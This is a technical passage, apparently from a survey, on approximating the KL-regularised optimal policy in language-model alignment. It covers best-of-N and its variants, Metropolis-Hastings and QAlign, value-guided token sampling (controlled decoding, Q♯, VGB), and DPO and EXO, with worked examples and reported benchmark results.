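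The formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. The formula is therefore accurate for a long essay, where δ is tiny, but may be far off for a question with a one-word answer. Researchers commonly compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, and on prompts with such short answers the formula overstates the KL divergence of best-of-N.

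On those plots, best-of-N comes surprisingly close to the exact solution. With normally distributed rewards, the best of 128 drafts beats the average draft by about 2.6 standard deviations, while the exact solution gains √(2 × 3.86), or about 2.8, at the same KL divergence of 3.86 nats. No method could do much better at that divergence. Mroueh and Nitsure prove in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain in reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence whenever the reference model's rewards have sub-gaussian tails, meaning that extreme rewards are at least about as rare as under a normal distribution.

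Yang and colleagues give a stronger result for a simplified language model that draws each token independently from the same distribution, with a reward that is a sum of per-token scores. If responses have m tokens, the KL budget is δ nats per token and N = exp(mδ), then the difference in reward per token between best-of-N and the exact solution goes to zero as m grows, and so does the KL divergence between them divided by m.

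Two features of this theorem limit its practical relevance. The total divergence may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the length. N also grows exponentially with the length. At 0.1 nats per token, 100 tokens require 22,000 drafts and 200 tokens require 485 million. Yang and colleagues also ran a numerical check that relies less on the assumptions. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL divergence from best-of-N to the exact solution with the same budget stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5.

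These comparisons all match best-of-N to the exact solution with the same KL budget. A developer who has chosen β in advance needs a different comparison, because the exact solution that best-of-N approximates changes as N grows. In the four-response example, four drafts come closest to π* for β = 1, with a regret of 0.085. Sixteen drafts raise the regret to 0.40, almost as high as the 0.48 from leaving the model unchanged. The sixteen-draft distribution is within 0.08 nats of π* for β = 0.5, so it approximates the solution to a problem with a weaker KL penalty than the developer chose.

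Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, estimate which β best-of-N corresponds to for a given N, assuming that the rewards come from one or two normal distributions. When a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 is enough, their formula gives β of about 0.63 for N = 16, 0.41 for N = 128 and 0.32 for N = 1,024. The match is rough because, although the most likely reward is the same, the spread of rewards shrinks as N grows under best-of-N and stays constant under the exact solution.

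Soft best-of-N connects best-of-N to π*, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. It reduces to best-of-N as β goes to zero with N fixed, and converges to π* as N goes to infinity with β fixed. Drawing more samples therefore brings soft best-of-N closer to a fixed target, whereas it makes best-of-N optimise the reward more strongly. Whether that is desirable depends on how reliable the proxy reward is.

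### A better use of the same drafts

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm is a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. In its simplest form here, it takes the first draft as the current response and then considers the others in turn. A new draft replaces the current one with probability

min{1, exp((r_new − r_current)/β)}.

The procedure always accepts a draft that improves on the current one and sometimes accepts a worse one. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for any number of drafts, its output is at least as close to the target as soft best-of-N's. The result holds for KL divergence in both directions and for a wide family of other measures. They state it for combining policies, but the proof also covers reward-tilted targets such as π*.

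Calculating the regret for the four responses at β = 1 gives:

| Drafts | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N | Metropolis-Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
| 128 | 1.22 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Plain best-of-N happens to come closest of the three methods with two drafts, but Metropolis-Hastings is far ahead with 16. Each extra draft in Metropolis-Hastings multiplies the shortfall in D's probability by 1 − 1/5.9, or 0.83, so the coverage coefficient also determines how quickly this shortfall shrinks.

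The practical advantage of Metropolis-Hastings over resampling appears small. Kurennoy and colleagues combined a model tuned for accuracy with one tuned for brevity, and enumerated continuations of up to four tokens on 50 grade-school maths questions. Halfway through a response, with the two models weighted equally, Metropolis-Hastings with two drafts reduced the average KL divergence from the target by 97 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for resampling. But that divergence was only 0.0013 nats to begin with. On full responses, the two methods differed in accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points.

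Neither method can return a response that is not among its drafts. Kurennoy and colleagues consider every rule that picks one of M independent drafts, including rules that know both distributions perfectly. They show that as responses get longer, M must grow roughly as exp(KL(π* ‖ π_ref)), or even the best rule will miss a substantial part of the target. In the family they work through, the KL divergence grows in proportion to length, so the number of drafts needed grows exponentially with length.

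Ziegler and colleagues allowed a KL divergence of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. An exact solution would take on the order of 400 independent drafts per prompt at 6 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats. Generating 400 drafts is practical for some purposes, but 22,000 is hard to justify for a sentence or two of positive text.

### Revising part of a response

The limit applies to independent drafts. A method that builds on its earlier drafts can escape it, and QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith propose, does so by keeping the beginning of the current response and rewriting the rest. It belongs to the family called Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample is a random modification of the one before. One step goes as follows:

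1. Pick a position i uniformly at random in the current response y.
2. Keep the tokens before i and let the reference model write a new ending, which gives a candidate y′.
3. Accept y′ with a probability chosen so that the chain settles into π*. Otherwise keep y.

The Metropolis-Hastings rule supplies that probability. Write q(y → y′) for the probability of proposing y′ from y with a cut at position i. The rule accepts with probability

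min{1, [π*(y′) q(y′ → y)] / [π*(y) q(y → y′)]}.

The first part of the ratio is

π*(y′)/π*(y) = exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y).

Z appears in both π*(y′) and π*(y), so it cancels. For the second part, proposing y′ means picking position i, with probability 1/|y|, where |y| is the length of y, and then generating the new ending. Going back means picking i with probability 1/|y′| and generating the old ending. Since both responses share the same beginning, π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y) is the probability of the new ending divided by that of the old one, and it cancels against the same two probabilities in the proposals. What remains is

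min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × |y|/|y′|}.

So the rule needs only the rewards and lengths of the current response and the candidate. At β = 0.5, a candidate of the same length whose reward is lower by 1 has a 14 per cent chance of acceptance, and a candidate with the same reward but twice the length has a 50 per cent chance. Length matters because a longer candidate can be cut in more places, which makes any particular move back to the current response less likely. Since the rule uses no token probabilities, QAlign could also run on a closed model that lets users supply the start of a response for it to continue.

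QAlign can reach a high-reward answer in far fewer attempts than independent drafting. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, the reference model gets each one right with probability 1/10, and the reward is the number of correct sentences before the first error. An independent draft is entirely correct about once in ten billion attempts. At each step, QAlign has about a 1 in 10 chance of cutting at the first wrong sentence and a 1 in 10 chance of then fixing it. If β is small enough that the chain rarely accepts a lower reward, it reaches a fully correct answer in roughly a thousand steps.

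This works because the reward gives credit for partial success. If the reward is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else, all imperfect answers get the same reward, so it can't guide the chain from one to a better one.

### How QAlign performed

Faria and Smith ran two sets of tests, both with models of 8 billion parameters. In each, QAlign produced a series of samples and then chose its final answer by voting. For questions with a definite answer, it returned the most common answer among the samples. For open-ended tasks, it returned the response whose wording overlapped most with the other samples.

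The first set used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with a reward model trained specifically on maths problems. It compared QAlign with best-of-N, a majority vote over ordinary samples, and a weighted vote in which each ordinary sample counts in proportion to exp(r/β). Each method had up to 4,096 samples per problem. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, best-of-N was ahead of QAlign at first, but its error rate began to rise as the number of samples grew, while QAlign's kept falling. GSM-Symbolic alters the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses, which makes the reward model less reliable. QAlign only matched the majority vote on these problems, even though the majority vote does not use the reward model.

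The second set used Tülu-3-8B, whose developers released both the supervised model and a version trained further with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs, along with a general-purpose reward model. With 1,024 samples per question, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
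| Weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Majority vote, DPO model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

The gap of almost 14 points between QAlign and best-of-N is not a fair measure of the value of sampling from π*, because QAlign returns the consensus of many responses while best-of-N returns only the one with the highest reward. Voting alone takes the supervised model to 62.3, so most of the gap would exist without any reward model.

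The weighted vote is a better comparison because it and QAlign would give the same answer with unlimited samples. QAlign's 7.9-point lead must therefore come mostly from representing the target better with a limited number of samples. When β is small, most ordinary samples get little weight in the vote. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.5, then 1,024 weighted samples carry about as much information as 19 samples drawn from π*. But more than half of the lead comes from IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, on which the weighted vote did very badly.

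QAlign's win over the DPO model is also narrower than the averages suggest. The DPO model was slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks, and QAlign's higher average comes mainly from TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions. Still, matching or slightly beating preference training without training the policy is impressive.

These results don't show how close the samples were to π*. Faria and Smith measured benchmark accuracy, which is not the KL-regularised objective, and they didn't measure the divergence. They also chose β (1 in the first set of tests and 0.5 in the second) so that the chain would accept about half of its proposals. That is sensible tuning for a sampler, but it means they picked a target the chain could explore easily. The tests provide little evidence of how the sampler would perform with a β chosen for other reasons, especially a small one.

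### How long the chain has to run

QAlign converges to π* as the number of steps goes to infinity. Faria and Smith give no bound on the mixing time, the number of steps the chain needs before its distribution is close to the target. Karan and Du (2025) warn in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the mixing time of such chains can be exponential, and that long responses make this worse. The hardness results for small β imply that no polynomial bound can hold in general unless P = NP or something equally surprising holds.

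Early decisions are a likely cause of slow mixing. If the strategy of a 1,000-token proof is set at token 10, a uniformly random cut has only a 1 per cent chance of falling early enough to change it. In 1,024 steps the chain would have about ten chances to change strategy, and each time a new, unrevised attempt would be compared with an answer that the chain had already improved.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, analyse this in a model where responses form a symmetrical tree and all complete paths are about equally likely. With uniform cuts, the mixing time is at least proportional to the length of the response divided by the position of the first real choice. They instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, so that the mixing time grows with the number of choices instead of the number of tokens. On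 MATH500, a set of competition problems, cutting at these points raised the accuracy of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B from 67.4 to 71.9 per cent with the same number of steps. They sampled from a power of the reference distribution, not from a target defined by a learned reward, and their method needs the model's token probabilities.

Even a chain that mixes well is slow to run, because each step can start only after the previous one finishes. QAlign cuts the response in the middle on average, so it generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent drafts. But with 500-token answers, 1,024 steps still mean generating about 256,000 tokens in sequence. Given enough hardware, independent drafts can all be generated at once, in the time the longest one takes. When Kurennoy and colleagues generated three drafts in parallel instead of one, the average delay rose by only 16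 to 20 per cent.

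## Can the exact solution be generated token by token?

QAlign and the other whole-response methods rely on a reward defined only for complete responses. The value function V scores partial responses, so a sampler can use it to guide the choice of each token. With a perfect V, sampling from π* is easy.

The next-token rule given earlier multiplies each reference probability by the value of the extended response and renormalises. For a response of H tokens, the probabilities of the chosen tokens multiply to

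π_ref(y | x) × V(y_≤1)/Z × V(y_≤2)/V(y_≤1) × … × exp(r(x, y)/β)/V(y_<H).

The last numerator is exp(r/β) because a complete response has no remaining tokens to average over. Every intermediate value cancels, leaving π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, which is π*.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) measures the saving with a token-level coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of π* to π_ref for any single next token. In the four-response example at β = 1, this coefficient is 3.1, compared with 5.9 for whole responses. The gap can grow exponentially with length. If π* doubles the probability of the right token at every step, as in the all-zero example from Botta and colleagues, the token-level coefficient is 2, while the whole-response coefficient is 2^H for a response of H tokens.

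V works for sampling, but using it to search for the best response can fail. Suppose responses are strings of random bits. A response that begins with 1 gets a reward of 0.5. One that begins with 0 gets 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. For a β that Rohatgi and colleagues choose (about 0.04 for 40 bits), beginning with 1 has twice the value of beginning with 0, so π* begins with 0 a third of the time and its average reward is 0.67. Beam search keeps only the highest-valued beginnings. Unless it keeps exponentially many, it discards every response that begins with 0 and gets a reward of 0.5.

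### Learning the value function

The difficulty has moved into V. Computing it exactly is at least as hard as computing Z, so developers estimate it from completions instead:

1. Sample complete responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Label every beginning of each response with the final exp(r/β).
3. Train a network to predict the label from the beginning, minimising the squared error.

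The prediction that minimises squared error is the average label, which is V. The method is exact if it has unlimited data and a network that can represent V.

A small β makes V hard to estimate. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model completes a given beginning correctly with probability p. Then V = 1 − p + p exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, V is 1 for a beginning with p = 0 and about 23 for one with p = 0.001, but it takes thousands of sampled completions to tell the two apart.

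*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoids these extreme labels by predicting the average reward itself. Its sampler multiplies each token's reference probability by the exponential of its predicted average reward divided by β. This solves an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence separately at each token, rather than maximising J over whole responses. The exponential of the average, which this sampler uses, is smaller than the average of the exponential, and the difference is greatest when a few completions are very good and the rest are poor.

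*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this matters. Going left always earns a reward of 0.1. Going right earns 1 with probability 0.05 under the reference model and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.05. Suppose the reference model goes each way half the time. At β = 0.1, the exact solution goes right more than 99 per cent of the time and earns 0.997 on average, because it can also steer the later choice. Controlled decoding goes left 62 per cent of the time and averages 0.44. Reducing β to 0.01 lowers controlled decoding's average to 0.11, although a smaller β should increase the reward.

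Mudgal and colleagues also used their scorer on blocks of text. They generated several continuations of up to 32 tokens, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated the process. With response length as the reward, six candidates per block did about as well as best-of-50 on both reward and KL divergence. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token control improved little on the trained baselines. Choosing between blocks helped much more but still fell short of best-of-N. The scorers agreed with human preferences on about 63 per cent of test pairs, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model. Longer blocks generally gave better results, perhaps because fewer choices then depend on a noisy scorer.

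Q♯ targets the right quantity by learning the whole distribution of rewards that the reference model would earn from a given beginning, from which V can be computed for any β. For pass/fail rewards, the network only has to estimate p. A guided sampler soon reaches beginnings that the reference model rarely produces, and a network trained only on the reference model's responses may be badly wrong there. Q♯ therefore collects training data by using the current guided sampler to write the first part of a response and the reference model to write the rest, then retrains the network on the resulting rewards.

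Zhou and colleagues prove that the average regret over training rounds goes to zero if the network can represent the true reward distributions. Their bound on the regret is proportional to the vocabulary size. It is weak when β is small because it also contains a factor that can reach exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

They used that β in their experiments, in which a value network with 1 billion parameters guided Llama models with 8 billion on maths problems. The accuracies are percentages for a single response, and the KL divergences from the reference model are in nats:

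| Test and reference model | Reference accuracy | Controlled decoding: accuracy | Controlled decoding: KL | Q♯: accuracy | Q♯: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 6.39 | 78.4 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 7.43 | 85.1 | 3.67 |
| MATH500, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 15.27 | 27.1 | 7.14 |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 8.69 |

Q♯ beat controlled decoding in every row with half the KL divergence or less. It was still a long way from the exact solution. At β = 0.1, π* answers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time on any problem that the reference model solves even 1 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, a majority vote over eight responses from the unguided Llama 3 was right for 85.8 per cent of problems, so the reference model must solve at least that many fairly often. A single response from Q♯ was right for 78.4 per cent. (The tests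 also used a temperature of 0.8 and cut off unlikely tokens, so even a perfect value function would not have produced π* exactly.)

### How small errors grow

Rohatgi and colleagues use two small examples to show how token-by-token sampling fails with a value function that looks accurate.

In the first example, the reference model picks a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and a response is valid if it contains no c. The exact solution picks a or b with equal probability at each step. Suppose the learned value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the last token is a, and correct otherwise. The sampler then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 0.524 for ε = 0.1.

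One such choice has little effect, but every choice is biased towards a. Over H tokens, the excess of a's grows in proportion to εH, while the random variation in their number grows only as √H, so the ratio of the excess to the random variation grows as ε√H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, grows at this rate until it levels off near its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

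The errors build up because the terms in the exact formula no longer cancel. At each step, the sampler divides by the average learned value of the possible extensions. That average equals the learned value of the text so far only if the value function is consistent, meaning that it is exact for some reward, even if not the intended one. A consistent value function doesn't amplify errors with length, but regression doesn't guarantee consistency.

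In the second example, tokens are 0 or 1 with equal probability under the reference model, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and β = 1/H. The exact solution picks 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73, at every step. Suppose the learned value lags one token behind, so that each partial response is given the true value of that response without its last token. This estimate is always within a factor of 2 of the true value, but it is the same for both candidate tokens, so the sampler reproduces the reference model. The objective is then 0.50 for any response length, while the maximum is 0.62.

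This value function still shows whether the previous token was good, but only after that token has been chosen. A sampler that can only add tokens cannot go back and replace it.

### Deleting tokens

Botta and colleagues had already tried a sampler that can backtrack. Their theory assumes a perfect checker, but for their experiments they trained a single linear layer that takes the language model's internal activations as input. When this checker rejects a partial response, the algorithm deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely ones and continues generating. It backtracks at most a fixed number of times.

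They first trained a small transformer on the Dyck grammar, strings of correctly nested brackets such as "[()]". On prompts where the model tended to fail, allowing up to four deletions of six tokens raised its accuracy from 33 to 92 per cent. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, allowing up to four deletions of four tokens cut the errors from 462 to 200. They also asked CodeLlama, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters, to write 800 test cases for a Python function. The share of distinct, correct test cases rose from 66.0 to 71.4 per cent, but the baseline's standard error was 4.2 points, so this gain is uncertain. The method also produced more distinct, correct test cases per model query than the alternatives. With a perfect rule-based checker, the share reached only 71.9 per cent, which suggests that the language model limited the result.

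The aim there was to find valid strings, and nothing in the deletion rule makes their frequencies match π*. VGB, the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, chooses the probability of deletion so that they do. It treats all partial responses as a tree, with the empty response at the root and complete responses at the leaves, and takes a random walk on it. Write V̂ for the learned value, and use the true exp(r/β) for complete responses. From a partial response y_≤h, one step goes as follows:

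1. With probability 1/2, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next token the weight π_ref(next token) × V̂(extended response), and give deletion of the last token the weight V̂(y_≤h).
3. Pick one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

At a complete response the only move is deletion, and at the empty response the only moves are additions.

This works because the walk takes each branch, from either end, with probability proportional to the same weight. For the branch leading to a partial response, that weight is the response's reference probability times its learned value. By a standard result on random walks, the long-run time spent at any point is proportional to the total weight of the branches that meet there. A complete response has only one branch, with weight π_ref(y | x) exp(r/β), so complete responses appear in exactly the proportions of π*, whatever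 the errors in V̂ at partial responses.

In the delay example, 65 per cent of moves after a 0 are deletions, compared with 41 per cent after a 1, so the late information about the previous token now has an effect.

### What the guarantee requires

Suppose V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V for every partial response and the final reward is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that after about H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, the walk is at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it is, its distribution is within δ of π* in total variation. Restarting until the walk ends on a complete response brings the total to about H³ steps, and making it spend more time at complete responses reduces this to about H². Each step also requires evaluating the candidate tokens.

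In both failure examples, the value function is accurate to within a constant factor, so VGB handles them in polynomial time. This is consistent with the earlier hardness results, because in the hard cases even a value function that accurate is hard to compute.

The quadratic running time is easy to see when V̂ is perfect. Deletion then has the same weight as all additions together, so the response is equally likely to grow or shrink at each move, and such a walk takes about H² moves to cover a distance of H. For 500 tokens, that is about 250,000 moves, whereas token-by-token sampling with a perfect V needs 500. Treating whole sentences as single steps would make H much smaller, but the coverage coefficient is larger for a sentence than for a token.

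A bound on the error at every partial response is hard for a trained network to meet. Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse a weaker condition, under which the ratios V̂/V and V/V̂ need to be at most 1 + ε only on average over partial responses drawn from π*. The number of steps then grows as H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. VGB gives most responses that are typical under π* a probability not much smaller than π* does, but its regret may still be substantial.

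Ordinary regression doesn't meet even this condition, because it controls the error only on beginnings drawn from the reference model. In one of the paper's counterexamples, π* depends on beginnings of H/2 zeros, which the reference model almost never writes. The learned value function has an average error of 2^(−H/2) under the reference model, about one in a million for H = 40. Yet it contains no information about a response that has half the probability under π*, so no algorithm that relies on it can find that response except by chance. Q♯ addresses this mismatch by collecting data from the guided sampler, but its guarantee covers token-by-token sampling, not VGB.

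### Tests and successors

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained value functions and pass/fail rewards. On the Dyck grammar, they gave a small transformer an unusual 16-bracket prefix and trained the value function on 10,000 completions. With a similar number of model queries, VGB achieved a combination of accuracy and diversity that no setting of the two blockwise baselines matched. They also tested 12 other unusual prefixes, giving every method access to the true final reward. The positions of opening brackets were closer to those under π* with VGB than with token-by-token sampling, except early in the value function's training.

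The evidence from code is thinner. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 24 per cent lower than that of token-by-token sampling. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and on the number of distinct ones.

To save time, these experiments stopped the walk at the first complete response. The theorem does not cover this version of the algorithm, which can bias the output. The bias can be calculated for the delay example. The last token is 1 with the correct probability of 0.73, because it is chosen using the true reward. That probability is 0.63 for the token before it and 0.67 for the one before that, and it gets steadily closer to 0.73 for earlier tokens. Stopping early therefore keeps most of the benefit on long responses, at least in this example.

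Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) prove in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that the quadratic number of queries is nearly unavoidable. Any algorithm with values accurate only to within a constant factor needs on the order of H²/log²H queries in the worst case, which settles a question open since 2010. Methods that advance many partial responses in parallel can finish in about H rounds, but their total work is still about H². The lower bound does not apply if π* is known to belong to a small enough class of distributions. Golowich and colleagues regard this as a first theoretical account of why updating a model's weights while it works on a problem can help.

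VGB can delete only the last token, so correcting an early mistake means deleting everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) removes this restriction for masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order. Its walk can blank out any token, and Jeon, Vuong and Tao prove that it still needs only about H² steps. The weights must be chosen carefully, because a direct extension of VGB's rule converges exponentially slowly. In tests on repairing faulty bracket strings, the new walk reached near-perfect accuracy in far fewer moves than VGB.

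*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outputs and measures the effect of value errors on a two-dimensional problem with a known target. With the largest errors, the Wasserstein distance to the target fell from 2.78 after 512 complete samples to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 that an exact value function achieved. Methods that could not fully correct earlier steps kept the wrong proportions when the errors were large.

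## Can a model be trained towards the exact solution without reinforcement learning?

Samplers such as QAlign and VGB leave the reference model's weights unchanged, so they need extra computation for every response. Training moves that computation up front, and the trained model then generates at its ordinary speed. Training is usually done with reinforcement learning, but a model can also be trained to fit the distribution π*. Such a method has to work without Z(x) and without a ready supply of samples from π*.

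### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues get rid of Z by comparing responses in pairs. Solved for the reward, the formula for π* gives β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Only the gap between two rewards matters in the Bradley-Terry model, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]),

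where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In the four-response example at β = 1, π* multiplies the reference probability of D by 5.9 and that of A by 0.29. The logarithms are 1.77 and −1.23, which differ by 3. This is the reward gap between D and A, and σ(3) = 0.95 is the share of people who prefer D.

DPO puts the model being trained, π, in the place of π* and makes the recorded human choices as likely as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

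−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every Bradley-Terry reward can be written in this form for some policy π, up to a constant for each prompt. For π* in the example, the implicit rewards are −1.23, −0.23, 0.77 and 1.77, which are the original rewards minus log Z.

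Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit reward. That probability is 0.5 at the start, when π equals π_ref, and about 0.05 once the implicit reward of the preferred response is 3 higher than that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

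DPO's loss is lowest at π* if the Bradley-Terry model is right, the network can represent π*, and there are unlimited comparisons covering all responses. Fixed preference data often don't cover all responses, so DPO can produce a policy quite different from π*.

### Matching odds within a group

Ji and colleagues start from the identity that regret equals β KL(π ‖ π*) and estimate this divergence from samples. Their method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), does the following for each prompt:

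1. Draw K responses y₁, …, y_K from the reference model.
2. Compute the ratio π(y_i | x)/π_ref(y_i | x) for each response, and divide it by the sum of the K ratios to get p_i.
3. Compute exp(r(x, y_i)/β) for each response, and divide it by the sum of the K exponentials to get t_i.
4. Adjust the model to reduce Σ_i p_i log(p_i/t_i), which is KL(p ‖ t).

Dividing by the group's sums takes the place of computing Z. Under the reference model, the average of π/π_ref is exactly 1, so K ratios add up to about K when K is large. The average of exp(r/β) is Z, so the exponentials add up to about KZ. The ratio p_i/t_i therefore approaches π(y_i | x)/π*(y_i | x), and the loss approaches the reverse KL. Ji and colleagues prove that, as K → ∞,

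∇L_EXO → ∇KL(π ‖ π*) = −(1/β) ∇J(π).

Using KL(t ‖ p) instead gives what they call the general form of DPO, and for this loss they prove that

∇L_DPO → ∇KL(π* ‖ π).

Ordinary DPO is the case K = 2 with a human choice in place of t. The correspondence becomes precise if β is split into two factors, β = β_π × β_r, where the ratios in step 2 are raised to the power β_π and the rewards in step 3 are divided by β_r. DPO has β_π = β and β_r = 1, while the steps above have β_π = 1 and β_r = β.

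### What is exact about EXO

The guarantee holds only in the limit of large groups, and it applies to J itself only when β_π = 1. For other splits, the limiting gradient is that of a modified objective, which evaluates the policy proportional to π^β_π × π_ref^(1 − β_π). The modified objective has the same maximiser if the network can represent every distribution, but may not otherwise. Ji and colleagues used β_π = 0.1 or 0.5 in their main experiments, so the limiting gradient there was not exactly the gradient of J.

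Their groups had four or eight responses, but a group needs more the further the policy has moved from the reference model. In the four-response example, 81 per cent of groups of four contain no D, even though D has a probability of 0.29 under π*. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a group would need about 22,000 responses before the sum of the ratios settled near K. A group that contains only responses the policy no longer produces gives the optimiser almost no information about the policy's current behaviour. If training accidentally makes a bad, previously rare response common, samples from the reference model are unlikely to include it. Reinforcement learning would detect the problem because it scores the policy's own responses.

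Small groups are less of a problem than this suggests when the network can represent π*. Making p equal to t in every possible group requires π/π_ref to be proportional to exp(r/β), so π* minimises both losses for any K of at least 2. A small K changes how training proceeds, but it can change the minimiser only if the network can't represent π*.

### What the direction of the KL changes for a pair

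With K = 2, KL(p ‖ t) and KL(t ‖ p) are both zero exactly when p = t, so for a single pair with known rewards the two losses have the same minimiser. They still differ in how strongly they correct errors. The policy's margin is log(p₁/p₂). If the target margin is 3, then at a margin of 0 the slope of the reverse-KL loss is 0.75 and that of the forward-KL loss is 0.45. If the policy is confidently wrong, with a margin of −6, the slopes are 0.02 and 0.95 respectively. EXO's reverse-KL loss therefore gives a stronger correction at a margin of 0 but barely corrects a pair that the policy confidently ranks in the wrong order.

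The losses also lead to different policies when the network can't fit all pairs at once. In the earlier restricted policy class, where C is always three times as likely as D, the best policy for β = 1 gives C and D a combined probability of 0.591, and forward KL gives them 0.616. With pairs drawn from the reference model, the reverse-KL loss gives 0.591, which happens to match the best policy. DPO with unlimited comparisons gives 0.577, so it errs in the opposite direction from forward KL. The claim that DPO minimises forward KL describes its general form with very large groups, and can be misleading about DPO with pairs.

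EXO also differs in its labels. When only human choices are available, it gives the chosen response a target share of 1 − ε and the rejected one ε, with ε = 0.001. This keeps the reverse KL finite and sets the same target margin, log(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9, for every pair, however close the responses are in quality.

Real comparisons are noisy, so suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability q. Averaged over many labels, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of log[q/(1 − q)], which is the Bradley-Terry reward gap. Setting the derivative of EXO's average loss to zero instead gives a margin of (2q − 1) × 6.9, which is 3.2 for a reward gap of 1 (q = 0.73) and 6.3 for a gap of 3. So the preference-only version of EXO doesn't converge to π* for the Bradley-Terry reward, even with unlimited data and a network that can represent anything. It tilts the policy two to three and a half times as strongly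 as DPO does with the same β_π.

### How EXO performed in 2024

Ji and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue IMDB film reviews with positive sentiment. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and plotted reward against KL divergence for checkpoints from each method. EXO earned more reward than the alternatives at the same KL divergence, both with preference pairs and with a learned reward model. Its curve changed little when the groups grew from four to eight responses. General DPO beat ordinary DPO with groups of four but got worse with groups of eight, which Ji and colleagues attribute to forward KL. The restricted example is consistent with this, since the combined probability of C and D rises from 0.577 at K = 2 to 0.616 in the limit, passing the best value on the way. However, the effect on the objective in that example is tiny.

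They then trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to write helpful replies in dialogues. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of the reference model and with the responses that people had chosen in the preference data. The win rates were, in per cent:

| Method | Summaries, against reference model | Summaries, against chosen | Dialogue, against chosen |
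|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, preference pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| EXO, preference pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| General DPO, reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| PPO, reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Best-of-128, reward model | 83.5 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| EXO, reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 | 60.0 |

GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per comparison, with one response each, so every figure has a standard error of up to 5 points. EXO's lead over general DPO on summaries is too large to be chance. Its lead over PPO is suggestive, and its 4-point lead over best-of-128 could easily be chance.

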